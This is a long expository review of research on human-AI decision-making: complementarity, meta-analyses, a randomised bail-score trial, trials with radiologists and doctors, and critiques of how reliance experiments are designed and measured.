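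With real data, the researchers train one program to predict the outcome from the person's decisions and another to predict it from those decisions plus the model's output. They then choose the best actions according to each program's predictions and compare their scores. This method gives people credit for what they know even if they express it badly. If it rains on 60% of the days when a forecaster says 90%, the program learns to treat her 90% as 60%.

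For chest X-rays, where the task was to predict abnormal results on two blood tests, the measure showed that the radiologists' written reports and each of five models contained information the other lacked. This left room for them to complement each other.

People often leave such information unused. In an experiment on spotting deepfakes (videos altered by AI), the model's predictions held about 65% of the available information. People's unaided judgements held about 15%, which rose to only about 30% after they saw the predictions. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that unaided people made especially poor use of a flickering face, a clue the model used well, and that seeing the model's predictions closed only part of that gap.

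Guo and colleagues also tested whether the measure predicts which model will help people more. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate models. One model used two facts labeled only "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that participants couldn't interpret them. This model had more to add, according to the measure. It reduced people's errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other model, a very small advantage.

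The model with more information to add reduced errors more than the other model only when a display highlighted where it had information people lacked. With the display, errors fell by 6.94 points for that model and 5.31 for the other. Without it, they fell by about 5.9 and 6.3 points, respectively, if the groups were about the same size. The measure therefore shows what a perfect user could gain from a model, but people may not gain that much unless something directs them to the information it adds.

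### Managers and sales forecasts

One way to avoid the person's distortion is to combine the two forecasts with a formula. In 1990 the marketing researchers Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch combined models' and managers' forecasts of catalogue clothing sales and coupon redemptions. In all five data sets, the combination beat both the model and the manager alone. On average it explained 16% more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two. They recommended giving the model and the manager equal weight.

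This is complementarity, since the average beat both the managers and the model, but nobody in the study made a decision after seeing a model's output. The study simply averaged each manager's forecast with the model's, giving them equal weight. Equal weighting also depends on the manager and the model being similarly accurate. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average beats the model only when the manager's mean squared error is less than three times the model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 1.7 times.

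Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) studied the more common arrangement, in which a computer forecasts demand and a planner adjusts the forecast. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of the four, the adjusted forecasts were more accurate on average than the computer's alone. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Planners also did worse when they raised a forecast than when they lowered it, apparently because of optimism.

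The western weather forecasters showed the opposite pattern before their training, when their large departures from MOS were the ones that made forecasts worse. The two groups probably had different reasons for their changes. A planner who doubles a forecast may know about a promotion that the computer doesn't, which is like knowing about a broken leg. A planner who adds 3% is probably adjusting the forecast without any such information.

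### The average across experiments

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These are the differences in standard deviations:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
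|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating something | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people with models outperformed people alone (augmentation), but they did not outperform both people alone and models alone (complementarity). They did better on tasks such as writing or making images than on decisions, but only 34 results came from such tasks, and the average gain in those results could be due to chance.

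Whether people with a model outperformed either alone depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, a model was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, less than the model's 73% alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the model. A simpler explanation may account for part of the difference. In over 95% of the cases, the person made the final decision, so she could keep her own answer when in doubt. That works well if she is usually right, but it leads to more mistakes if the model is usually right.

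Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. *AutoAnalysis* covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

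The first figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains. The second is based on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone. Still, two nearly separate sets of experiments showed the same pattern.

### A judge with a risk score

Most of those experiments took place outside people's real jobs, but *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge decided whether to release someone on a signature or require cash bail. A computer calculated a risk score for every case and recommended one or the other, but the judge saw the score and recommendation in only a randomly chosen half of cases. The interim data cover 1,891 cases.

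As in the New York bail study, nobody knows how the people who weren't simply released would have behaved if they had been, but random assignment still makes it possible to compare the judge's decisions with and without the score. Suppose 70 of every 100 people in each group would cause no trouble if released. If the judge releases 57 of those 70 without the score and 60 with it, unnecessary bail orders fall from 13 to 10, a difference of 3. The difference would still be 3 if the unknown total were 65 or 75, as long as it was the same in both groups.

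The score made little difference. The judge released 705 people on a signature in each group. When the judge hadn't seen the score, 211 of them went on to new criminal activity and 218 missed a court date. When the judge had seen it, the numbers were 202 and 221. None of the differences in the rate of wrong decisions was statistically significant. The judge did read the score, since agreement with its recommendation rose from about 70% of cases without it to 75% with it.

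Following the recommendation alone would probably have produced worse decisions than the judge's, because it would have led to more unnecessary bail. The trial had no group in which the computer decided, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for this comparison. When the language model Llama 3 was given the same facts used to calculate the score, its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

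*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai, 2025), a talk on the same trial, mentions information that the judge may have had but the score did not use. A police officer's affidavit described the arrest, and a defence lawyer could describe the person's family and job. The judge therefore had the kind of private information that complementarity requires. But the score used the person's age and criminal history, which the judge probably knew already, and this would explain why it added so little.

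The Dane County result doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that a model could do much better than New York's judges. They compared the judges and the model at the same release rate. In the Dane County cases where the judge hadn't seen the recommendation, it called for cash bail 37% of the time, and the judge imposed it 25% of the time. Part of the recommendation's poor performance was therefore due to the county's cut-off, and a more lenient one might have done better.

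The conclusion also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. For violent crime, the data clearly favour the judge only if one considers an unnecessary bail order at least about a third as bad as a release followed by a violent offence. Many people would consider it much less bad than that, in which case the trial is inconclusive.

### Radiologists and doctors

In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain.

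The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of that reading, although both came from the same image. This second error is called correlation neglect, and the study is the best evidence that it affects experts at their own work. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

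An early trial also found little benefit from giving doctors a language model. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Half the doctors used GPT-4 and half used the usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

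Later trials found clearer gains. In 2025, Goh and colleagues reported on 92 doctors who decided how to manage patients' care, such as whether to start a treatment. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. Their scores were about the same as those of GPT-4 alone.

Another 2025 trial, by Selin Everett and colleagues, tested a different way for clinicians and a language model to work together. The model and each of 70 clinicians made a diagnosis independently, and the model then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and differed. Clinicians were 85% accurate when they saw the model's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% with ordinary resources. The model alone scored 90%, which was not significantly better than clinicians using it in either order.

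All three trials therefore had both baselines, and none found complementarity. But they used written cases, which gave the doctor and the model all the same relevant information. A doctor couldn't notice that a patient was wincing or had left out part of the story. The trials could reveal an advantage in reasoning, but their design removed most of the advantage doctors get from information the model lacks.

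In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. A language model checked the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupted only if it found a likely mistake. Clinicians who had the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. This is augmentation, an improvement over clinicians alone. A comparison with the model alone would have meant little, because the model relied on what the clinician had asked, seen and written down.

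### Whether poor designs explain the shortfall

Many researchers attribute the negative average more to the experiments than to people and AI. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that designers have concentrated on explanations, trust and interfaces, and have neglected factors such as time pressure and who has which information.

Some evidence suggests that dividing the work between the person and the AI helps. In almost all the experiments in the 2024 analysis, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, pairings that divided the work also did better than those that didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the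 difference, which needs a direct test.

The evidence for the usual proposals for better design is weaker. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but a person can achieve such gains just by following a better model more often.

The other half of the reply is that the average includes many tasks where the AI was already far ahead. This is correct, and it means that the average of −0.23 depends on the mix of tasks studied. A rough calculation from the table suggests that the AI was stronger in about 70% of the comparisons. If it had been stronger in 46%, the average would have been about zero. But these tasks are still fair to include, because they are the ones in which an employer or a hospital is most likely to want the AI, and their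 number is growing.

### Stronger models

As a model improves, the person has to be right more often when she overrules it. Take the earlier example of a person who is right in 75% of cases, with errors unrelated to the model's, and replace the 80% model with stronger ones:

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | Share she must settle correctly to match it | Most she could add |
|---|---|---|---|
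| 80% | 35 | 57% | 15 points |
| 95% | 27.5 | 86% | 3.75 points |
| 99% | 25.5 | 97% | 0.75 points |

With the first model, she needs to choose a little better than a coin toss would. With the last model, she should overrule it only when she is nearly certain, and even perfect choices would correct fewer than one case in a hundred. That small gain may still matter if the cases she corrects are the dangerous ones.

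The trials with doctors used models of the GPT-4 generation, and current models are far better. Doctors are probably now less likely to improve on a model's answer to a written case. People working with models fell further short of the better of the two alone in the 2026 analysis than in the 2024 one, as would be expected if models had improved, but the two intervals overlap and the tasks differed.

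A model that improves by making better use of the same records still lacks the information that only the person using it has, such as a defence lawyer's account of a defendant's family. For that reason, Amin and colleagues expect the overlap between the person's information and the model's to stay fairly stable until the model gains access to a new source, such as a camera in the consulting room. They suggest training models to predict what people miss instead of what people already know.

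Language models also allow a different division of labour. A doctor could give the Leeds program only the information on its form, but she can tell a language model that a patient seems frightened of her husband and ask what that implies. The doctor then contributes information and leaves much of the weighing to the model, which is close to what Dawes wanted from experts. This should reduce double counting, because the model can identify which facts it and the doctor share. The doctor still has to notice such details.

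## Whether the experiments can show what they claim

Many of the experiments described so far concluded that participants relied on the model too much, too little or at the wrong times. To draw that conclusion, a researcher has to know what the participants should have done. The outcome of a decision is a poor guide to this, because a sensible decision can end badly.

The computer scientists Hullman, Kale and Hartline propose a stricter test in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025). The test is whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best choice from all the information the experiment gave her. If she couldn't, the researchers have no grounds for calling the real participants biased for not making that choice. Hullman, Kale and Hartline first made this argument in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*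 (2024).

### A decision problem and its best answer

A decision problem, by their definition, has an uncertain state, information about that state, a set of possible actions and a rule that scores each action in each state. In their example, a traveller decides whether to book a flight. The uncertain state is whether the flight will leave late. Her information includes the route, the airline, recent delays and a model's prediction, and she needs some idea of how often flights like this one leave late. She can book or decline, and her payoffs in dollars are:

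| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Decline | −0.50 | +0.80 |

If *p* is the chance of a delay, booking is worth 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* = 0.5 − 1.5*p* on average, and declining is worth −0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p* = −0.5 + 1.3*p*. Booking is therefore better only if *p* is below 1/2.8, or about 36%.

Suppose the model always predicts the more likely outcome. For flights with a 40% chance of delay it predicts "no delay", but the traveller should still decline. Over 100 such flights, booking every time would lose her $10 and declining every time would earn her $2. The prediction will be correct for the 60 flights that leave on time, so a researcher who counts how often people reject correct predictions would record 60 cases of under-reliance, even though she made the right decision every time.

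The researcher counts both kinds of mistake equally, although one is worse for the traveller under the payoffs. Hullman and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge answers by the same rule they use to pay participants. They allow an exception when participants state a probability and earn money under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, because the researcher can then work out which action that probability would justify under other payoffs.

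Participants also need enough information to arrive at the 40%. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study that tells people the model is 80% accurate but not how often flights leave late, and that shows a "confidence" figure without making clear what it measures. Suppose the model predicts 20 delays in 100 flights and is right about 8 of them, and predicts that the other 80 flights will be on time and is right about 72. It is 80% accurate, but only 40% of its predicted delays happen. A participant who loses the same amount for either mistake should ignore those predictions, but the study doesn't give her enough information to know that.

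### Four ways to lose

When the problem is complete, a researcher can ask where a participant went wrong. Hullman and colleagues distinguish four sources of loss. Suppose that 20 of every 100 flights leave late, and that a storm warning precedes 16 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80. Of the 40 flights with a warning, 16 leave late, which is 40%, so under the payoffs above the traveller should decline them. Here are four ways she could end up booking one:

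| Source of loss | Her mistake | Chance of delay she arrives at |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | She thinks only 10% of all flights leave late | 23% |
| Receiver | She overlooks the warning | 7% |
| Updating | She has all the facts but raises her estimate too little | 30%, for instance |
| Optimisation | She books because the flight will probably be on time | 40% |

Her choice is the same in every row, so an experimenter can't identify the cause from the choice alone. It would help to ask her for the probability as well. It would also help to ask beforehand how often she thinks flights leave late. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, the radiologists who treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading had an updating loss, which a clearer display of the prediction would not have fixed.

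If nobody told the traveller how common delays are, the researchers can't count the loss in the first row as her mistake. She may also have misunderstood the instructions, which could produce any of the four losses. A test for one kind of loss is therefore always partly a test of whether participants understood the task.

Small payoffs are another problem. A traveller who ignored every storm warning would lose about 5 cents a flight on average, or roughly a dollar over 20 flights. Some researchers doubt that paying participants for good decisions makes them try harder. Hullman and colleagues reply that one shouldn't expect it to when looking at the information earns participants so little, and they advise simulating an ideal participant before running the experiment.

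A fully specified decision problem can still be useless for judging people's decisions. In another imaginary study, people look at election forecasts, decide whether to vote, and receive 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election. The researchers conclude that an animated chart leads to better voting decisions because people who see it respond more to how close the race is. But voting costs nothing and doesn't affect the simulation, so neither choice is better. If voting cost 25 cents, the best choice would be never to vote, and the experiment would mostly measure participants' confusion.

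### The audit

Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 of the experiments that Lai, Chen and colleagues had surveyed, all published between 2018 and 2021. Seven dealt with matters such as perceived fairness or taste in music, which have no correct answer. The papers on the other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information to find the best choice, and three of those did so in only some versions of the experiment. Another 25 (64%) did not and so failed the test, and the papers on the remaining four left out the details needed to tell.

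Of the 39 studies, only seven consistently judged participants' answers by the same rule used to pay them, while 25 used a different rule. At least 14 paid everyone the same amount regardless of their answers. Some researchers also told participants how accurate the model had been in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

How many studies pass the audit depends on judgement. In a blog post about an earlier round, Hullman reported that 6 of 35 passed, because she and Kale had then set aside 11 studies instead of 7. Either way, most failed. The sample comes from computing and language-technology conferences and stops in 2021, so it can't show whether hospital trials or later experiments do better.

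At least one much older programme comes close to meeting the standard. The western weather forecasters had probabilities, a consistent score and weekly feedback, so conclusions about how they used the guidance are better supported than conclusions about a crowdworker after 20 unexplained cases.

The criticism applies to only part of the evidence. Hullman and colleagues accept that if people chosen at random to see a model's predictions are more accurate than people who don't see them, the predictions caused the improvement. The averages that Vaccaro and colleagues calculated compare performance in this way, so they don't depend on judging anyone to be biased. It is much less certain why people sometimes do worse than the model. They may reason badly, or nobody may have told them how good the model was or what they were supposed to achieve.

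### Relying too often or in the wrong cases

A person can follow a model about as often as she should and still follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the problem of how often people follow a model from the problem of when they follow it, in response to seemingly conflicting results in earlier experiments. When people with a model do worse than the model alone, they would have done better by always following it, which suggests under-reliance. Yet researchers who counted the errors often found that most came from accepting wrong advice, which they called over-reliance.

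The earlier example of a person who is right in 75% of cases and a model that is right in 80% shows how the method works. In their 35 disagreements she switched to the model's answer 21 times, 9 of them wrongly, and she finished with 78 correct answers out of 100. Suppose now that the cases are medical scans, and that she can see which ones are blurred:

| | Clear scans | Blurred scans |
|---|---|---|
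| Disagreements | 20 | 15 |
| Model right | 16 | 4 |
| Person right | 4 | 11 |

The best policy is to follow the model on clear scans and herself on blurred ones. That settles 27 of the disagreements correctly and, with the 60 cases in which both were right, gives a total of 87. Guo and colleagues call this the rational benchmark, *R*. The baseline, *R*₀, is the better of the two alone, here 80. They then work out the best score she could have reached while switching exactly as often as she did, *R*ₘ. With 21 switches it is about 86.5, since she would have to switch on all 20 clear scans and one blurred one. Her actual score, *B*, is 78. The two losses are:

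reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Her reliance loss is about 7% of the possible gain from combining the two, and her discrimination loss is about 122%. They add up to more than 100% because she did worse than the model alone. She switched in 60% of the disagreements, close to the ideal 57%, but she would have scored the same by choosing those 21 cases at random. She needs to learn that the model is bad at blurred scans, since advice to trust it more or less would hardly help her.

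Even someone who followed the best policy would accept the model's wrong answer on four clear scans and reject its right answer on four blurred ones. The usual definition counts the first four as over-reliance and the other four as under-reliance, although nobody with the same information could have done better.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, including Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews. In that study, the best possible score was only slightly above the model's, because the participants' judgements added little. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of finding complementarity, whatever participants saw on the screen.

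They also found that telling people the model's accuracy reduced discrimination loss more than highlighting words did, and suggested that the accuracy figure had helped people tell good advice from bad. That seems doubtful, because the same figure appeared with every review. People who saw it also followed the model more often, which could explain the result. Someone who always copies the model has no discrimination loss, because she never has to choose between its answer and her own.

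The second reanalysis covered the law-school questions in the study by Bansal and colleagues. Participants had achieved complementarity, but only a small part of the possible gain. They relied on the model more than was ideal, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept its answers. An explanation that only lowers people's general trust in the model would therefore help little here, because they need to know which questions it tends to get wrong.

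In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Their original analysis found no clear difference between people who saw the model's prediction immediately and people who answered before seeing it. In the reanalysis, the amount that people who answered first relied on the model was closer to ideal, but they were slightly worse at telling when to rely on it. People also performed better when they stated a probability than when they answered yes or no, which fits the weather forecasters' success with small adjustments.

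The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with reviews and law questions, because a researcher needs several similar cases to know how often a model is right about them. Guo and colleagues' main calculation lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the same outcomes that determine its score, which inflates that score. They confirmed their conclusions with a second method that groups similar cases, but the size of the remaining gap is less certain than its existence. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit a forecaster who settles on 70% after seeing 80%.

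### Rival measures of reliance and trust

Most researchers still judge reliance by outcomes, and they don't agree on how. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches in their 22 experiments. Ten used the "traditional" view, which looks only at whether the advice and the final answer were right. Ten used the "appropriateness" view, which counts only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Two used the "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence helped or harmed. The same behaviour can receive quite different labels:

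| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

The woman reading the scans over-relied on the model 9 times under the appropriateness view and 14 times under the traditional view, which also counts the 5 cases in which she and the model were both wrong from the start. If two papers report different amounts of over-reliance, the difference may therefore come only from their definitions.

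Questionnaires about trust don't solve the problem, because they measure an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. A patient may accept a treatment she distrusts because it is the only one available, or trust her doctor but be unable to afford what he prescribes. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021), in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, reviewed 83 papers that reported results about trust. Only 22 defined it, and they used 11 different definitions.

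The most common definition of trust, from Lee and See, is an attitude that someone or something will help a person achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Only three of the 11 definitions mention vulnerability, though it affects how researchers should design experiments. A crowdworker paid a fixed amount to label hotel reviews loses nothing by following a bad model. Her answers may show what Vereschak and colleagues would call confidence rather than trust, and confidence is a poor guide to whether a patient would trust the same kind of system with her health.

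### Simple tasks and inexperienced participants

Results from one task may not apply to another, and researchers have seldom recorded the relevant differences between tasks. *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2023) reviewed 127 papers and found only a few that had considered how complex their task was. The review measured complexity by the number of separate pieces of information a person has to process, the number of steps, and how much either changes along the way. A task that shows seven facts about a defendant and a model's prediction has eight pieces of information. Most tasks had fewer than ten, but one that combined loans and recidivism had 132.

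The few direct tests of complexity have had mixed results. In two of the cited studies, showing people more facts made them perform worse with a model or struggle to detect its errors. A third found no effect, apparently because participants learned as they went.

Counting steps is a crude measure of complexity, since Salimzadeh and colleagues treat every case a participant judges as another step. A factory task with 210 questions about drinking glasses scored 420, while one medical diagnosis task scored 1. Their other findings don't depend on the step count. Among the least complex tasks, more than 93% had low stakes and needed no specialist knowledge, and about two-thirds of all the studies didn't state the stakes.

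In 59% of the papers that Vereschak and colleagues reviewed, participants had no previous experience of the task or the system. Studies with crowdworkers averaged 340 participants, compared with 51 in the other studies. A larger sample makes the average more precise, but it doesn't make crowdworkers' decisions more representative of judges' decisions.

Experts are harder to assess by Hullman and colleagues' standard because they know things that the researchers didn't tell them and that the researchers may not know. Hullman and colleagues suggest recording the expert's own prediction first and treating it as part of the available information, as Guo and colleagues do. But Vereschak and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory rarely receive a recommendation after they have decided. The reanalysis of Fogliato's experiment also suggests that answering first changes how people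 rely on the model.

### Decisions without an agreed payoff

Some researchers object to the standard itself. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) argues that Guo and colleagues' method works only for "small-world" problems, in which everyone already knows the options and the value of each outcome. On this view, a person decides well when she represents the problem in a way that fits her goals and chooses a suitable strategy. Treating every study without defined payoffs as merely descriptive would exclude the decisions that matter most.

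Both sides agree that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision, although *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* concedes that this feels unnatural. If a hiker injured her head, few people would call her choice successful, even if she had made it sensibly. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can judge her reasoning without first saying what she stood to gain and lose.

In a comment on Hullman's blog post, a researcher who studies deteriorating hospital patients described a hard case. The possible responses range from giving fluids to calling an emergency team, so it is hard to list them all. If a treated patient doesn't collapse as predicted, researchers can't tell whether the patient would have collapsed without treatment.

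In *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, Hullman replies that someone who can't define a good outcome shouldn't evaluate decisions. Researchers can still describe what doctors do. They could also find out which outcomes doctors care about and build those payoffs into a later experiment. But they can't report that doctors made bad decisions without defining a good one.

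If people merely disagree about the payoffs, Hullman suggests trying several. In the flight example, a late flight costs the traveller $1, and she should book if the chance of delay is below 36%. If she were going to a wedding and a late flight cost her $2, the threshold would fall to about 26%. If her plans were flexible and it cost her only 20 cents, the threshold would rise to 50%. All three travellers should book at a 20% chance of delay and decline at 60%. A researcher can therefore call booking at 60% a mistake without knowing which traveller is booking, but can't do so at 40%.

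Another defence of loosely defined experiments is that they are more realistic, since people in ordinary life follow their own goals and hunches. Hullman and colleagues answer that participants don't bring those goals with them, because a wrong answer in an online study doesn't have the consequences that a wrong decision can have in ordinary life. When the instructions are vague, each participant guesses what the researchers want, and there is no reason to expect those guesses to resemble the goals people have outside the study. The standard is a fixed reference for measuring how far people depart from the best choice, and it doesn't assume that they are rational.

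One of Hullman's readers wanted officials to feel responsible for the people who lose out from their decisions, such as decisions about which families receive help with health insurance, whether or not this led to better decisions. Changing the payoffs doesn't easily capture this value. Hullman accepted that such responsibility may be part of a doctor's role, but expected it to conflict at times with efficiency or with reducing harm across a population.

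Hullman's argument is convincing where researchers accuse people of bias or over-reliance, because calling a decision wrong requires a standard for judging it. Her critics are right that much of the skill in a difficult decision is working out the options and goals, which an experiment can't test if it fixes both in advance.

Some comparisons are useful even without exact payoffs. In the eight-hospital trial of the Leeds program, perforated appendices and unnecessary operations both became less common, which is an improvement under any payoffs that count both as harms. But in the Dane County bail trial, the conclusion about the computer's recommendations depended on how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a new violent crime. With more data, researchers could measure both kinds of error more precisely, but someone would still have to decide how much each matters.

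## The calls for a science of human-AI decision-making

Since 2021, several groups have called for a science of human-AI decision-making, partly because researchers who disagree about how to judge a decision can't easily combine their results. The groups want to know when a model's output helps people decide, and to give designers advice that holds beyond a single experiment. But they disagree about what the science should study and which theory should unify it.

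### A common description of the experiments

Lai and colleagues made their call in a survey published in 2021 and presented a revised version at a conference in 2023. They complained that experiments were scattered across research communities with different questions and methods, so nobody had a coherent overview. To provide one, they searched the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of leading conferences on human-computer interaction, fairness and language technology, then followed citations from the papers they found. Of more than 130 papers, they kept the 80 or so in which people worked on a decision task. One member of the team recorded each paper's task, the help participants received and the measures used, and the whole team sorted the entries into categories. They didn't search medical or psychology journals directly, so hospital trials could enter the survey mainly through citations.

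In their survey, Lai and colleagues warn against assuming that a result applies throughout a domain such as medicine, where tasks range from diagnosing cancer to labelling doctors' notes. They propose comparing tasks by what is at stake, how much expertise they require, whether they have a correct answer, and where that answer comes from. In what they call an emulation task, people supply the correct answer, such as whether a film review is positive, and the model learns to imitate them. In a discovery task, the answer comes from events, such as whether a defendant is arrested again, and the model may find patterns that nobody knew about.

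This distinction could explain some of the conflicting results on explanations. A careful reader can see from highlighted words that a model has misread a film review, but a judge can't tell from a defendant's record whether an odd pattern the model relied on really predicts arrest. Lai and Tan's participants had the same difficulty with fake hotel reviews.

The survey also found that researchers had concentrated on explanations, partly because computer scientists kept inventing new kinds to test. Studies usually tested only one or a few kinds of help at a time, so a designer could learn little about how to choose between an explanation, a confidence score and a statement of the model's overall accuracy, or how to combine them.

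Measures varied even more. Some researchers measured trust with a single question and some with several, while others recorded how often people followed the model. Many wrote their own questions and didn't publish them, so nobody else could repeat the measurement. Researchers also paid much more attention to accuracy than to how long decisions took or whether people were satisfied with the process.

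Lai and colleagues ask for common frameworks to describe tasks, kinds of AI help and measures. With these, someone comparing two experiments could see that one task required expertise and the other didn't, and test whether this explains the different results. They also want more replication and longer studies outside the laboratory. They think human-computer interaction researchers too often just evaluate what AI researchers have built, and that studies of what people need should influence what gets built.

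Such frameworks would make results easier to compare, but the field also needs a theory that predicts results. Knowing that a task requires expertise isn't enough to predict whether experts will rely on the model too much or too little.

### What people believe about the model

The cognitive scientists Steyvers and Kumar look for that theory in psychology. They describe three challenges: understanding when people and AI can do better together than either alone, finding out what people believe about the AI, and deciding when to show its advice and how much to show.

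Their second challenge concerns a person's "mental model", meaning her beliefs about what the AI can do and what will happen if she relies on it. People start with expectations that depend on the task and on how researchers describe the AI, then revise them with experience. Even without being told the right answers, they can learn something about the AI's accuracy by checking whether it agrees with them when they feel sure. This works only if their confidence is justified, because a doctor who is confidently wrong will think less of a model that is right.

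Researchers can't observe these beliefs directly, so Steyvers and Kumar recommend cognitive modelling, which means inferring hidden beliefs and strategies from what people do. For example, when a doctor agrees with a model that a scan shows cancer, she may have copied the model or reached the same answer herself. Suppose that, of the scans the model labels as cancer, she calls 60% cancer when she works alone and 80% when she sees the model's answer. If seeing the answer never makes her drop a cancer diagnosis she would have made alone, then she switched to the model's answer in about half of the cases where she would have disagreed. Researchers can estimate reliance this way without making doctors answer before they see the advice, which can change how they use it.

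Steyvers and Kumar also criticise experiments in which researchers make up the AI's answers. Researchers can set how often a simulated AI is wrong, but real models tend to make some of the same mistakes as people. If the simulated AI's mistakes are unrelated to people's, participants and the AI have more opportunities to correct each other than they would if the model were real, so the experiment may exaggerate how much people could gain from using AI.

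They expect AI systems to model their users too. An assistant that recognised that a doctor was in a hurry could show her less detail. She might welcome the shorter explanation but still miss an error by the AI. In a 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, people were more likely to notice the AI's errors when they had more time.

### A common scale from decision theory

Hullman and colleagues think that much of the theory the field needs already exists. Statisticians and economists had worked out the main ideas of statistical decision theory by the 1950s, including how to define the best choice for someone with limited information. In their audit, Hullman and colleagues found that experiments had rarely given participants enough information to find that choice.

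Decision theory would also give researchers a common scale for comparing results across tasks. Suppose people with a model improve from 80% to 82% correct on one task, where perfect use of the available information would give 90%. On another task, they reduce their average error in estimating house prices from $50,000 to $45,000, where perfect use would reduce it to $40,000. They achieved 20% of the possible improvement on the first task and 50% on the second.

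This calculation shows how much people lose by using information badly, but not why they use it badly. Cognitive modelling could help explain why, so the two approaches complement each other. For instance, researchers can use decision theory to show that radiologists gain too little from an AI's predictions, then model the radiologists' reasoning to test whether they are counting the same image twice.

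### Teams and their surroundings

Most of this research concerns one person using one model, but many decisions in hospitals and banks involve several people. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) therefore study teams in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*. They start from research on collective intelligence, or what makes groups perform well, and examine how people and AI systems can share reasoning, memory and attention.

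When a team reasons about a decision, an AI can keep track of the team's stated goals, point out inconsistencies, or argue against the option everyone prefers. People settle conflicts between values. Gonzalez and colleagues insist that people also take responsibility for the decision, because nobody can hold an AI responsible for harm.

A team's memory depends partly on its members knowing who knows what. Psychologists call this transactive memory. An AI could find the record of a similar case from three years ago and identify the colleague who handled it. People would have to check whether the record was still accurate and add what nobody had written down.

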